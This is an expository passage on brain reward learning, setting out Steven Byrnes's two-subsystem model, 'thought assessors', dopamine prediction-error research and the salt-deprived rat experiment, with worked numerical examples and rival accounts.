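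Caligiore and colleagues also argue that Doya's division is too simple if one takes it to mean that the three areas learn separately. Dopamine and other chemical messengers act in all three, and the areas influence each other's output. When a person has to adapt a familiar movement to new conditions, for example, the basal ganglia might quickly find a rough solution, which the cerebellum then refines.

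*Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* (Byrnes, 2020) modifies the scheme further by distinguishing a reward signal ("you messed up") from a supervised one ("you messed up, you should have moved your leg"). The second is much more helpful, so Byrnes expects evolution to have used it wherever possible. If a ball hits you in the face, for instance, a simple circuit can determine that you should have flinched. But by then it's too late to flinch, so it helps to have a learner that can predict the blow from a shout or someone's raised arm.

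Byrnes suggested that the amygdala, like the cerebellum, learns in this way. In 2021 he added that he had overstated the cerebellum's role, and that it mostly speeds up responses that other areas have already learned. Its teaching signal would then often come from another part of the learning subsystem, such as the cortex. So in his model the steering subsystem doesn't supply every teaching signal, although it still supplies the goals.

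### Where the reward comes from

The equation takes r as given. In a chess program, a programmer writes the rule for calculating r, but in an animal, something in the brain has to turn a drop of juice into a quantity of reward. Schultz and colleagues showed information about reward arriving at the ventral tegmental area in a diagram, but they did not explain how the brain had computed it.

Computing reward can't be trivial, because juice is worth more to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk. The dopamine signal doesn't distinguish between kinds of reward, since the monkeys' neurons responded to a piece of apple much as they did to juice. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They concluded that other circuits probably analyze what the reward is.

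In the two-subsystem model, the steering subsystem computes the reward r from its own senses and innate rules. Houk and his colleagues had already assumed that the lateral hypothalamus signals primary rewards, and Byrnes extends the idea to every innate drive. δ is computed in the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are, by combining the steering subsystem's reward with the learning subsystem's predictions.

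The stimulation evidence for this is decent. The experiments on social drive in mice and on Huston and Borbély's thalamic rats show that signals from the hypothalamus can act as rewards and punishments, but not that all rewards start in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

A learned value can look like a reward computed in the cortex. By trial 6 in the example, the light produces a large error even though r is zero at that moment. Likewise, a dopamine response to a banknote could come entirely from V(s′). To find a reward that the cortex computes by itself, researchers would need something that was rewarding before the animal had learned what it led to, and that no simpler circuit could detect.

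### Where Byrnes departs from the textbook

In the textbook version, the critic predicts the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain's critic predicts something closer to the next reward the steering subsystem will signal. In his account, the steering subsystem usually has no independent evidence about how things are going, so it uses the critic's estimate. When it does have evidence, such as pain or the warmth of a sweater, it replaces the estimate with its own value, R. The error is therefore R − V(s) at those moments and V(s′) − V(s) otherwise.

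Both versions give the same numbers for the light and the juice, because there is only one reward and it comes at the end. They differ when a reward or punishment lasts. Suppose a stubbed toe produces a reward of −1 every second. A critic that adds up rewards without discounting them would learn a value of −20 for an injury that hurts for 20 seconds and −40 for one that hurts for 40. Byrnes's rule would give a value of about −1 for both. He thinks his version is more realistic, because people don't remember the longer pain as twice as bad. But he concedes that a critic that sums rewards could produce the same result with a more complicated reward function, and he doesn't think the difference is essential to animal intelligence.

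A more serious problem for any version is how slowly it learns. In the example, the light didn't produce an error until the third trial, because value moved back one step per trial. If a step lasts 0.3 seconds, a month contains nearly nine million of them, but people can look forward to a vacation a month away without having taken millions of vacations. Byrnes answers that some thoughts last much longer than one step. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite of the sandwich, so what the critic learns at the first bite also applies on the bus.

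In the earlier example, if the light and the pause shared a single value, the first juice would raise it to 0.5, and the light would produce an error of 0.5 on the second trial instead of the fourth. But with only a shared value, the animal couldn't tell when the juice was due, and the monkeys' neurons clearly reflected that timing. The brain probably needs both lasting thoughts and some representation of passing time.

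Byrnes also proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero when something unrelated interrupts, possibly through a pause in the firing of certain cells in the striatum. Suppose someone doing math homework considers taking a square root, and a moment later gets a phone reminder about an appointment. Whether the appointment is welcome has nothing to do with whether the square root was a good idea, so it shouldn't affect what the brain learns about that idea.

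### Rival accounts of the dopamine signal

Schultz and colleagues described dopamine neurons as fairly uniform, but in 2020 Dabney and colleagues reported that these neurons differ systematically. In recordings from mice given unpredictable amounts of reward, some neurons responded to a small reward as better than expected, while others responded this way only to a large one. The researchers proposed that the neurons jointly represent the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average.

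This can happen if neurons give different weights to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward of 1 comes half the time and nothing comes otherwise. If good surprises count three times as much as bad ones, the predicted reward V settles where 3(1 − V) = V, so V = 0.75. If bad surprises count three times as much, V settles at 0.25. Together, such estimates contain information about risk as well as the average reward. The evidence is correlational, and it would change only the details of the blueprint. An engineer would build a critic that predicts a range of outcomes, but would still have to write the reward function.

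In 2022, Jeong and colleagues made a more fundamental challenge. They argued that dopamine helps animals learn what causes rewards by looking back from each reward to what preceded it, rather than signaling a reward prediction error. Roughly, the animal compares how often a cue comes before a reward with how common the cue is in general. If a light comes before every drop of juice but is on only 10% of the time, the difference is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For a fan that hums all day, it is 1 − 1 = 0. In one of their tests, mice received sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience. Ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't predict this, because an unpredictable reward shouldn't become more surprising.

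Defenders of the standard account reply that its predictions depend on how the model represents time and the gaps between trials. Qian and colleagues argued in 2025 that a temporal-difference model with a suitable representation still explains dopamine signals when a cue becomes less informative about reward. This reply is reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if its representation of time can be changed to fit each new result.

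The two-subsystem model could hold even if Jeong and colleagues are right. Something would still have to decide which events are important enough to look back from, and the steering subsystem could do that. Byrnes's own 2020 sketch of supervised learning works in a similar way, comparing how often a signal occurs just before a teaching signal with how often it occurs overall. The equation for δ would have to be dropped and the learning algorithm would be quite different, but the division of labor between the two subsystems could remain.

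In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal that doesn't depend on value. They measured dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum in mice that had to move left or right depending on a sound. The signal resembled an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse took and the action it usually took in that situation. A simple version of a learning rule based on this error is h(s, a) ← h(s, a) + β(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the action. The rule strengthens the tendency to repeat whatever the animal does, and has less effect as the action becomes routine.

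Their evidence included interventions as well as recordings, so it supports more than a correlation. But they also found that this signal can't produce reward-guided learning by itself, because it would strengthen bad habits as readily as good ones. Reward prediction errors have to make the right action common first. An engineer following this design would add a second training signal for the actor and expect some habits to continue after their reward stopped. This matters more to the design than Dabney's result, because part of the system's behavior would no longer follow its current rewards. In flies and songbirds, dopamine also seems to carry teaching signals for quantities other than reward.

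None of these findings shows that the learning subsystem computes its own primary rewards, which would change the blueprint much more than they do. Experimenters could test for this by giving an animal an unexpected food it had never tasted, while silencing the signals that reach its dopamine neurons from the hypothalamus and the rest of the brainstem. If the neurons still fired a burst, and silencing the cortex eliminated it, the genome would seem to have put at least one reward rule in the learning subsystem, which is supposed to start with no built-in knowledge.

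## How fixed circuits can respond to learned concepts

If all primary rewards come from the steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem), food or pain could trigger them through that subsystem's own senses. Shame is harder to explain. In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would almost certainly feel ashamed, and in Byrnes's model much of that feeling comes from the steering subsystem. But the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, a colleague or a reputation. Those concepts are in the cortex, and each person has to learn them.

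The genome can't wire the neurons for "colleague" to a circuit for shame, for the same reason that it can't wire a mouse's escape response to its visual cortex. The mouse's colliculus can detect a hawk, but no simple detector could recognize a colleague.

### Why learned concepts are hard to reach

Byrnes calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Harnad asked how a computer program's symbols could be "grounded in anything but other meaningless symbols" (quoted in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, 2025). In his example, someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word in a Chinese dictionary and finds only more Chinese words (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023).

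Byrnes's problem is narrower than Harnad's. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes learned knowledge as a huge number of unlabeled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". These patterns may be well connected to the outside world through the senses, but a fixed circuit elsewhere in the brain can't identify which of them means "she thinks I'm stupid". A solution would explain how such a thought can cause shame, but it wouldn't settle Harnad's question of what gives a symbol its meaning.

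In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. They might try to reward the AI according to how many trees it believes there are, but before training they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees, so they can't write a program that reads this number from the network. Turner thinks the genome has the same problem with the concept of death. It can build a detector for cute faces, because it determines where signals from the retina arrive, but it can't build a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about dying.

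The genome could specify where to look for a learned concept if concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner argues against this, noting that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas, yet these people still care about others. His subjective estimate of the chance that the genome can access several interesting kinds of thought was about 4%, rose to 8% after a conversation and later fell to 3%.

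Some commenters thought Turner was too pessimistic. One argued that a crude innate detector only has to pick out roughly the right concept early in life, as when a chick imprints on whatever large thing moves nearby. Turner answered that a chick can see its parent directly, and asked what crude cue could pick out the idea of being cheated. Another commenter pointed out that circuits for regulating the body are older than the cortex. As the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, its thoughts become linked to those circuits, so the thought of an armed stranger activates the fear circuits. Turner expected some of this to happen but wanted evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

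### How a thought assessor works

Byrnes's answer is close to what these commenters suggested. In his model, a learning circuit that he calls a thought assessor finds the concept, so the genome doesn't have to.

1. The cortex perceives, remembers or plans something. Byrnes calls everything the cortex is doing at that moment the current thought.
2. A thought assessor receives many signals from the cortex and uses them to predict one particular steering signal, such as the signal for crying, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol.
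3. A moment later, the steering subsystem sends back the value that the prediction should have had. The error strengthens connections from neurons that would have improved the prediction and weakens those that made it worse.
4. The genome determines where the assessor's output goes. Different neurons may activate the crying assessor in different people, but its output always reaches the circuit for crying.
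5. The outputs of hundreds or perhaps thousands of assessors form a "scorecard". Fixed circuits can apply simple rules to it without any access to the concepts behind the scores.
6. For each signal, the steering subsystem either uses the prediction as if it were the truth (defer mode) or replaces it with a value of its own (override mode).

The steering subsystem can defer on one signal while it overrides another. Byrnes describes a two-way switch for simplicity, but expects that a real brain uses something more like a weighted average.

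The critic is the thought assessor that predicts valence, the brain's overall judgment of whether the current thought is good or bad. Byrnes thinks the critic takes up most of the striatum, while the assessors for bodily reactions occupy smaller areas, including parts of the amygdala.

### A child who learns to cry at the thought of a shot

Suppose a child sometimes gets shots at a clinic. Three signals from the cortex reach the child's crying assessor: x₁ for getting a shot, x₂ for the nurse and x₃ for a bright lamp. Each is 1 when it is part of the child's current thought and 0 otherwise. The assessor predicts

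P = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and all three weights start at 0. Each time, the steering subsystem overrides the prediction with the true value T, which is 1 if pain makes the child cry and 0 if nothing hurts. The weight of every active signal then changes by half the error, T − P.

| Occasion | Active signals | P | T | Error | w₁ (shot) | w₂ (nurse) | w₃ (lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shot, nurse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
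| 2 | Nurse, lamp | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Shot, lamp | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Shot, nurse | 1.13 | 1 | −0.13 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Nurse, lamp | 0.31 | 0 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 6 | Shot, lamp | 0.78 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

After the first shot, the assessor gives the shot and the nurse equal weight because they occurred together. Seeing the nurse without getting a shot lowers the weight on the nurse, and by the sixth occasion nearly all the weight is on the shot.

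That evening, a parent mentions that another shot is due tomorrow. The child imagines it, so x₁ is 1, the other two signals are 0, and P is 0.92. Nothing hurts, but the steering subsystem has no evidence about tomorrow, so it defers to P and sets the crying signal to 0.92. The child cries at the thought, even though the circuit for crying contains no information about needles. The error is 0.92 − 0.92 = 0, so the weights don't change.

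The example assumes that imagining a shot activates the same neurons as getting one. If imagining it activated them at half strength, P would be 0.46 and the child might only whimper. Byrnes finds the general idea plausible from everyday experience. Most people can't cry or salivate on command the way they can move a thumb, but they can often do so by thinking about something sad or delicious.

### Why the circuit needs both modes

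Suppose the steering subsystem always deferred to the assessor. At the first shot, the assessor would predict 0, the steering subsystem would send back 0, and there would be no error to learn from. If w₁ had started at 0.7 by chance, the child would always cry at the thought of a shot, because nothing would correct the prediction. Byrnes's circuit does adjust the prediction from one thought to match the prediction from the next, but if no true signal ever arrives, the predictions can all agree and still be wrong.

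If the steering subsystem always overrode the prediction, T would be 0 for the child at home, because nothing hurts. The error would be −0.92, and w₁ would fall to 0.46. After two more such evenings, it would be about 0.12. The child would then cry only once the needle went in. Similarly, the body couldn't prepare for a meal or a danger until it arrived. A person couldn't feel shame in front of a colleague, because the steering subsystem can't detect a colleague with its own senses.

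The steering subsystem therefore needs fixed rules for when to switch. Byrnes illustrates one with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away, which happened suddenly after about 15 minutes of terror. Afterward he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem eventually overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and that this retrained the assessors. The story fits the model well, but it would also fit many other accounts of how people lose a fear.

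A commenter found a possible flaw in defer mode. An assessor that predicts its signal 0.3 seconds ahead would have zero error if its output cycled up and down every 0.3 seconds, because each prediction would match the output 0.3 seconds later. Byrnes replied that a constant input should produce a constant output, and that bodily responses such as blinking can't alternate that fast. The commenter objected that neurons can oscillate even when their input is constant. Byrnes has only worked through the algorithm in his head, so a simulation would help settle whether the flaw is real.

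### From crying to laughter and shame

Crying was an easy case because pain supplied the true signal. Laughter shows how fixed circuits could use several scores at once. In Byrnes's theory, as Marblestone explains it, circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but nothing else suggests the danger is serious. Tickling and peekaboo meet this condition for a baby. As the child learns about awkward conversations and social threats, the same rule can apply to a joke. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats, though this doesn't test the claim about jokes.

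To produce shame, the steering subsystem also needs some indication of what another person feels. Byrnes suggests it gets this by accident. Suppose an assessor has learned to predict a cringe from the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" probably activates some of the same neurons, so the assessor responds weakly to that too. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. A fixed circuit could combine this weak response with the person's own state to produce a reward or punishment. In Marblestone's example, imagining the admired scientist's disappointment could trigger a negative reward.

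Such a response doesn't have to lead to kindness, since a different rule could make someone else's pain pleasant. The circuit must also distinguish a weak simulation of someone else's feeling from a weak feeling of one's own. Byrnes acknowledges that his simple version leaves out difficulties that took him years to work through. He believes in these simulations partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts, which is a good reason only for someone who already accepts the rest of his model.

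### Crude cues that teach precise concepts

Imprinting shows how a crude cue could teach an assessor to recognize one individual. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother but possibly a boot or a box, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that a simple detector in the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, responds to anything roughly mother-like. During those hours, the detector trains a "mother" assessor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, leaving the gosling with a detector for its own mother whose output goes where the genome specified.

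Byrnes offers this as an exercise and admits that he knows little about geese. A commenter pointed out that the gosling's brain keeps learning, so the neurons that represent its mother might change while the assessor stays the same, making the assessor gradually less accurate. Byrnes agreed that this could happen, but doubted that retraining the assessor on its own confident guesses would be safe, because it might drift toward responding to noise. Engineers would face the same problem with an AI that never stops learning.

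The 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman also starts with a crude cue. It learns about hands from moving objects, and then about gaze from hands. Knowing where people look helps with learning to attend to the same things as a caretaker, which helps with imitation and with understanding other minds.

In Ullman and colleagues' model, each learned concept provides labels for the next one. A thought assessor instead connects a learned concept to an innate reaction. The two ideas could work together, since a child who has learned to follow people's gaze has better information for predicting approval or anger. Ullman and colleagues' proposal is more concrete than Byrnes's because they built a computational model, but their model doesn't explain why the child would care about being watched.

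### Evidence from flies and mammals

Byrnes's proposal requires many separate teaching signals, each going to its own small learning circuit. The fruit fly's mushroom body has something similar. Marblestone reports that about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons send signals to different compartments there, and that they respond to various combinations of the fly's internal state and outside cues. This is good evidence that evolution can build parallel learners with separate teaching signals. But Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these signals, and the existence of the compartments doesn't show that the fly's brain ever defers to their predictions.

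There is less evidence in mammals. Byrnes cites a study of two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins. They respond in very different circumstances and connect to different cells, as he would expect if the genome assigned them to different assessors. He also points to dopamine neurons that become more active when something unpleasant happens, as a teaching signal for freezing in terror should but a general reward signal shouldn't. He dropped most of an earlier discussion of differences among dopamine neurons after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that at least one of the findings had another explanation.

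### Evidence from birdsong

A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult tutor's song and then practices until he can reproduce it. Nobody gives him food for singing well, so he must somehow construct his own reward function, as *Correctness is its own reward* explains. Birdsong is therefore a useful test of whether a dopamine signal can depend on something the animal has learned.

In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing adult finches. They sometimes played a distorting sound over a particular syllable, so the bird seemed to hear himself make a mistake. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the distortion could have come but didn't. This resembles a reward prediction error, except that it depended on the bird's own performance instead of a reward such as juice.

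Two groups extended this to juveniles in 2025. Kasdin and colleagues found that dopamine in the song area of the striatum rose when a bird sang a syllable closer to his eventual adult version than his recent attempts had been, and fell when the syllable was further away. Qi and colleagues also found that dopamine followed the quality of the song, and that some of its release came from the song circuits acting locally in the striatum, not only from the midbrain neurons.

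Experiments that interfere with dopamine suggest that it matters for learning and doesn't just reflect performance. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* reports that Bengalese finches with depleted dopamine were worse at correcting errors that researchers introduced into what the birds heard. The depletion may also have affected how much effort the birds made. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, a preprint by Xiao and Roberts (2026), reports that brief dopamine signals move from later in the song to its beginning as the song matures. When the researchers used light to suppress dopamine at the beginning of the song, adult birds' songs gradually deteriorated.

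Marblestone thinks the bird first develops something like a thought assessor for how well a sound matches the tutor's song, then uses it to train its own singing. He adds that the error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate, so the same learned comparison can have different effects in different situations. This is plausible, but Byrnes's assessors need a true steering signal to learn from, and it isn't clear what would provide one for a matching note. A crude detector for an adult singing nearby might, much as the optic tectum would by detecting a gosling's mother. Alternatively, a learned circuit in the forebrain might do the whole comparison and send the result to the dopamine neurons. The learning subsystem would then compute an important reward itself, and the steering subsystem might supply only the urge to copy.

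### What remains untested

Byrnes says he has no conclusive proof that the brain contains such a set of assessors. The switch between deferring and overriding seems untested. Nobody has shown that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem sends an assessor's prediction back to it as a teaching signal, then replaces that prediction when better evidence arrives. It's also unknown whether humans have hundreds of assessors, whether each is tied to one innate reaction, and whether a thought about a colleague causes shame through them.

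Researchers could begin with a simpler reaction in mice, such as freezing. They would need to record from a small group of amygdala cells, the cells they target in the steering subsystem, and the dopamine neurons that send signals back. If Byrnes is right, the returning signal should match the amygdala's prediction while a mouse waits for a shock it has learned to expect. The signal should differ from the prediction when the shock comes or when the mouse has waited long enough without one. Blocking only those differences should stop the mouse from learning a new fear or losing an old one, but it could still freeze at cues it had already learned.

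## Planning with a learned model, and the salt experiment

A child who dreads tomorrow's shot might hide before the trip to the clinic. To do this, the child has to predict the pain, and also think of hiding and judge that it would help.

An animal acting from habit relies on stored value, repeating what worked before without considering what will happen this time. An animal that plans uses its world model to predict an outcome, then judges whether it wants that outcome now. Researchers call habits model-free and planning model-based.

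In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain why a brain might use both planning and stored values. A planner can adapt as soon as circumstances change, but looking far ahead takes an enormous amount of computation. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. A stored value is available immediately, but after a change it stays out of date until new experience corrects it.

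### Evidence for habits and plans

The classic test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then disconnect the lever and make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat now presses less, it must have predicted the food and judged it by its new value, since pressing no longer brings any food to learn from. Rats can do this, but after a lot of training they tend to keep pressing.

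The persistent pressing looks like habit, but Dayan and Berridge suggest that after long training the rat may predict "something tasty" rather than one particular food. It would still want something tasty after that food had lost its appeal. Stopping is therefore stronger evidence of planning than continuing to press is of habit.

Dopamine release can also adapt quickly. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that a cue for food caused less dopamine release when male rats had eaten their fill, even before the rats had experienced the cue and the devalued food together. A single stored value for the cue couldn't have changed that fast.

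Daw and colleagues tested people in 2011 with a two-step task. A player first chooses between symbols A and B. A leads to one pair of further symbols 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time, while B has the opposite odds. The player then picks a symbol from that pair and may win money. Suppose A leads to its less likely pair and the player wins. Stored value favors A next time, because a win followed it. A planner would switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. The participants' choices showed both influences.

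The two influences may not come from separate systems. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) adapted the task and found signs that people's models of it also change their stored values.

Rats seem to consider options one at a time. In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded from hippocampal cells that normally fire when a rat is in a particular place. When a rat paused at a fork in a maze, cells for places ahead of it became active, first along one arm and then along the other. This is good evidence that rats can represent places they might go next, but it doesn't show that they were comparing how good those places were.

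### Comparing one thought after another

This kind of sequence is central to decision-making in Byrnes's model. A thought may include an action and its expected results. A thought with positive valence persists and can control the muscles, but if the valence is negative, the cortex drops the thought and tries another.

Byrnes imagines a fish swimming left toward its cave when it passes an opening on the right that leads to a feeding ground. The thought of turning right briefly replaces the thought of going to the cave. If the new thought scores worse, the old one returns and the fish swims on, perhaps after a slight twitch to the right. Byrnes suggests that this process could have evolved from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium moves in a straight line and occasionally turns in a random direction, but it turns less often while conditions are improving.

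He thinks the brain has to consider options one at a time because each thought involves activity across much of the cortex, so two thoughts would need the same neurons at once. He accepts that brains compare some simple actions in parallel. He argues for one-at-a-time consideration mainly from introspection, since people think of going to the gym and then of going to a café instead. This describes deliberate choice fairly well, but introspection can't detect comparisons that happen outside awareness.

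Habits work the same way in his model. Someone who often walks to a shelf for candy may at first need to think of the candy to find the walk appealing. After enough repetition, the thought "I'm walking to the shelf" has a positive valence of its own, and the person may set off without thinking of candy. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, objects to calling habits model-free because the cortex still models the action, even though the thought no longer includes the result.

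### From a first taste of cake to a plan

Byrnes's main example of a plan is getting a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake.

1. Before he has ever tasted one, his cortex has already learned about cakes, forks and bakeries by predicting what he would see, hear and feel.
2. He takes a bite, and innate circuits in his brainstem react strongly to the taste.
3. His assessors had predicted a much milder reaction. The error changes them, so the thought of eating this cake now predicts a high valence, as well as salivation and other bodily reactions.
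4. Two years later, the cake crosses his mind. The idle thought has a slightly positive valence, so it persists for a while.
5. He thinks of a way to get a slice. This thought scores higher than the daydream and replaces it. A definite decision scores higher still.
6. Going back to the daydream would lower the valence, so he tends to carry on until he is eating cake.

One reader pointed out a problem with the fifth step. Vividly imagining a mouthful of cake should activate the idea of eating it more strongly than looking for a cash machine on the way to buy ingredients does, but looking for the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain signals that distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, since people can tell them apart, and that the assessors learn early in life to use those signals. In January 2026 he rewrote his account so it no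 longer depends on what the signals are. His reply is plausible, but it relies on a part of the cortex he doesn't describe to do much of the planning.

The state of the body also matters. Someone who feels sick may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though they know they will enjoy it by then. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem receives a weak prediction of eating and lowers the valence because of the nausea. An experiment on rats tests this kind of effect much more directly.

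### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 female rats with three metal levers. Each lever came out of the wall while a sound played. After the salt lever appeared, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The sugar lever was followed by a sweet solution, and the control lever by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect.

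After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day the levers appeared again, at first without any solution.

| Lever | Behavior before the injections | Behavior in the new state |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | Turned away, sometimes pressing against the opposite wall | Approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it |
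| Sugar | Approached and nibbled it | No significant change |
| Control | Almost never approached it | No significant change |

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 centimeters of it. Over 80% also licked their lips or paws as they would for a pleasant taste, although none had tasted the solution in this state. The rats liked the solution when the researchers later gave it to them, but tasting it did not make the lever more attractive.

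Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever. They hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

Twelve rats is a small sample, but the change was large and specific to one lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier studies with similar results. Rats first tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. When the rats were later deprived of salt for the first time, they sought out the bitter or sour liquid even without salt in it.

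### Why one stored value isn't enough

Let V be the stored value of the salt lever and r the reward from the solution. After each squirt, V changes by α(r − V), where α is the learning rate. If r is −1 and α is 0.5, V is very close to −1 after 50 squirts. The injections give the rat no new experience of the solution, so V is unchanged when the lever next appears, and this rule predicts that the rat will back away.

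Even if the solution tasted pleasant (r = 1), the first taste would raise V only to 0 and the second to 0.5. Multiplying V by the strength of the rat's need wouldn't help either, because a negative V times a positive need is still negative.

Byrnes's explanation uses two assessors and one innate rule. One assessor guesses the valence, and the other predicts a salty taste. Under the rule, if the body lacks salt and a salty taste seems imminent, the steering subsystem replaces the valence guess with a positive value. The numbers below are only illustrative.

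| | Enough salt | Salt-deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Valence guess for the lever | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Prediction of a salty taste | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Response of the steering subsystem | Defers to the guess | Overrides the guess |
| Resulting valence | −0.9 | +0.9 |

Nothing learned has to change between the two columns. The rule also explains why the sugar lever, which didn't predict salt, became no more attractive, and why the rats began to avoid the salt lever again once their salt levels recovered.

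### When thirsty rats fail a similar test

The explanation has to account for a contrasting experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When they were tested thirsty, with the lever and chain no longer delivering anything, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the test strongly preferred the lever. Rats without that experience acted as if they didn't know sugar water would quench their thirst.

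Byrnes suggests that timing explains the difference. The salt came the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press, walk over and open a flap before drinking. He proposes that predictions of bodily events fade within seconds, at least in rats, while valence can spread back over many steps.

Another of Balleine's experiments supports him. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but they seldom opened the flap to the food. Their fullness affected only the last step before eating.

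Another result shows how past experience can look like innate knowledge. Thirsty rats did adapt immediately when the sugar water was more dilute, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had often drunk when thirsty. Byrnes admits that something similar could explain the salt result. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food, and the critic could have generalized from that. He thinks this is less likely, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

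### Rival explanations of the salt result

Robinson and Berridge explain their result with incentive salience, the pull that a cue has on an animal at a given moment. In their account, the brain recalculates this pull each time the cue appears, using both what the animal has learned and its current state. In the 2009 model, ignoring later rewards, the pull is roughly

learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the current state. If the learned value is −1 and κ is 1, the pull is −1. If κ rises to 10, the pull is −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, and the rat approaches.

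The formula allows a reversal, but the same κ would also make the sugar lever more attractive, so something has to limit the effect to cues for salt. Robinson and Berridge accept this and say the rats must have remembered the salty taste itself as well as how unpleasant it was. That brings their account close to Byrnes's, in which a separate assessor predicts the taste.

The two accounts differ mainly on where the brain combines the prediction with the body's need. Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in 21 other rats. In part of the nucleus accumbens, which belongs to the ventral striatum, salt-deprived rats that saw the lever had 1,700% more Fos than normal rats. Salt deprivation alone caused smaller increases in fewer areas. Seeing the lever while salt-deprived therefore affected this circuit, but Fos can't show whether the circuit combined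 the prediction with the need itself or received the result from the hypothalamus or brainstem.

A planner whose reward function depends on the state of the body could also explain the result. It would predict salt from the lever and compute a positive reward for salt because the body is salt-deprived. Dayan and Berridge favor a model-based explanation of this general kind. They note that remembered values wouldn't be enough, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of such strong salt.

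In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an older post that he now calls deprecated, Byrnes doubts that a brain could apply its true reward function to imaginary situations, because real rewards depend on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain areas. He proposes instead that fixed circuits respond to a limited set of predictions, such as a salty taste. This is still a restricted version of the idea he doubts, since the brain judges a predicted outcome by its current needs.

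A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is better evidence against a general planner. For some rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water. For others, it opened a door to plain water, while the salt-water door opened by itself. When the rats were later salt-deprived and both doors stayed shut, the two groups pressed equally often. If the rats were planning, those whose lever had opened the salt-water door should have pressed more. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage made the rats expect salt and motivated them to do something, and the lever was the obvious thing to try.

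Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show that stored values can work after all if there are several of them. Their learner keeps a separate value Vᵢ for each type of reward and adds them up according to current needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

If V₁ is the expected amount of salt, the weight m₁ could be −1 when the body has enough and +1 when it needs more. The lever's value would then reverse immediately, without planning. Millidge and colleagues also reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that some responded more to cues for food and others to cues for juice. They call this a preliminary test.

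Their account resembles Byrnes's, with V₁ in place of the salt assessor and an innate rule that sets m₁. But their separate values can include rewards far in the future, so thirsty rats should have preferred the sugar-water lever right away, unless the rats' brains didn't count sugar water as water. Together, the salt and thirst results slightly favor Byrnes, though he worked out his timing proposal after both results were known.

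### How well "model-based reinforcement learning" fits

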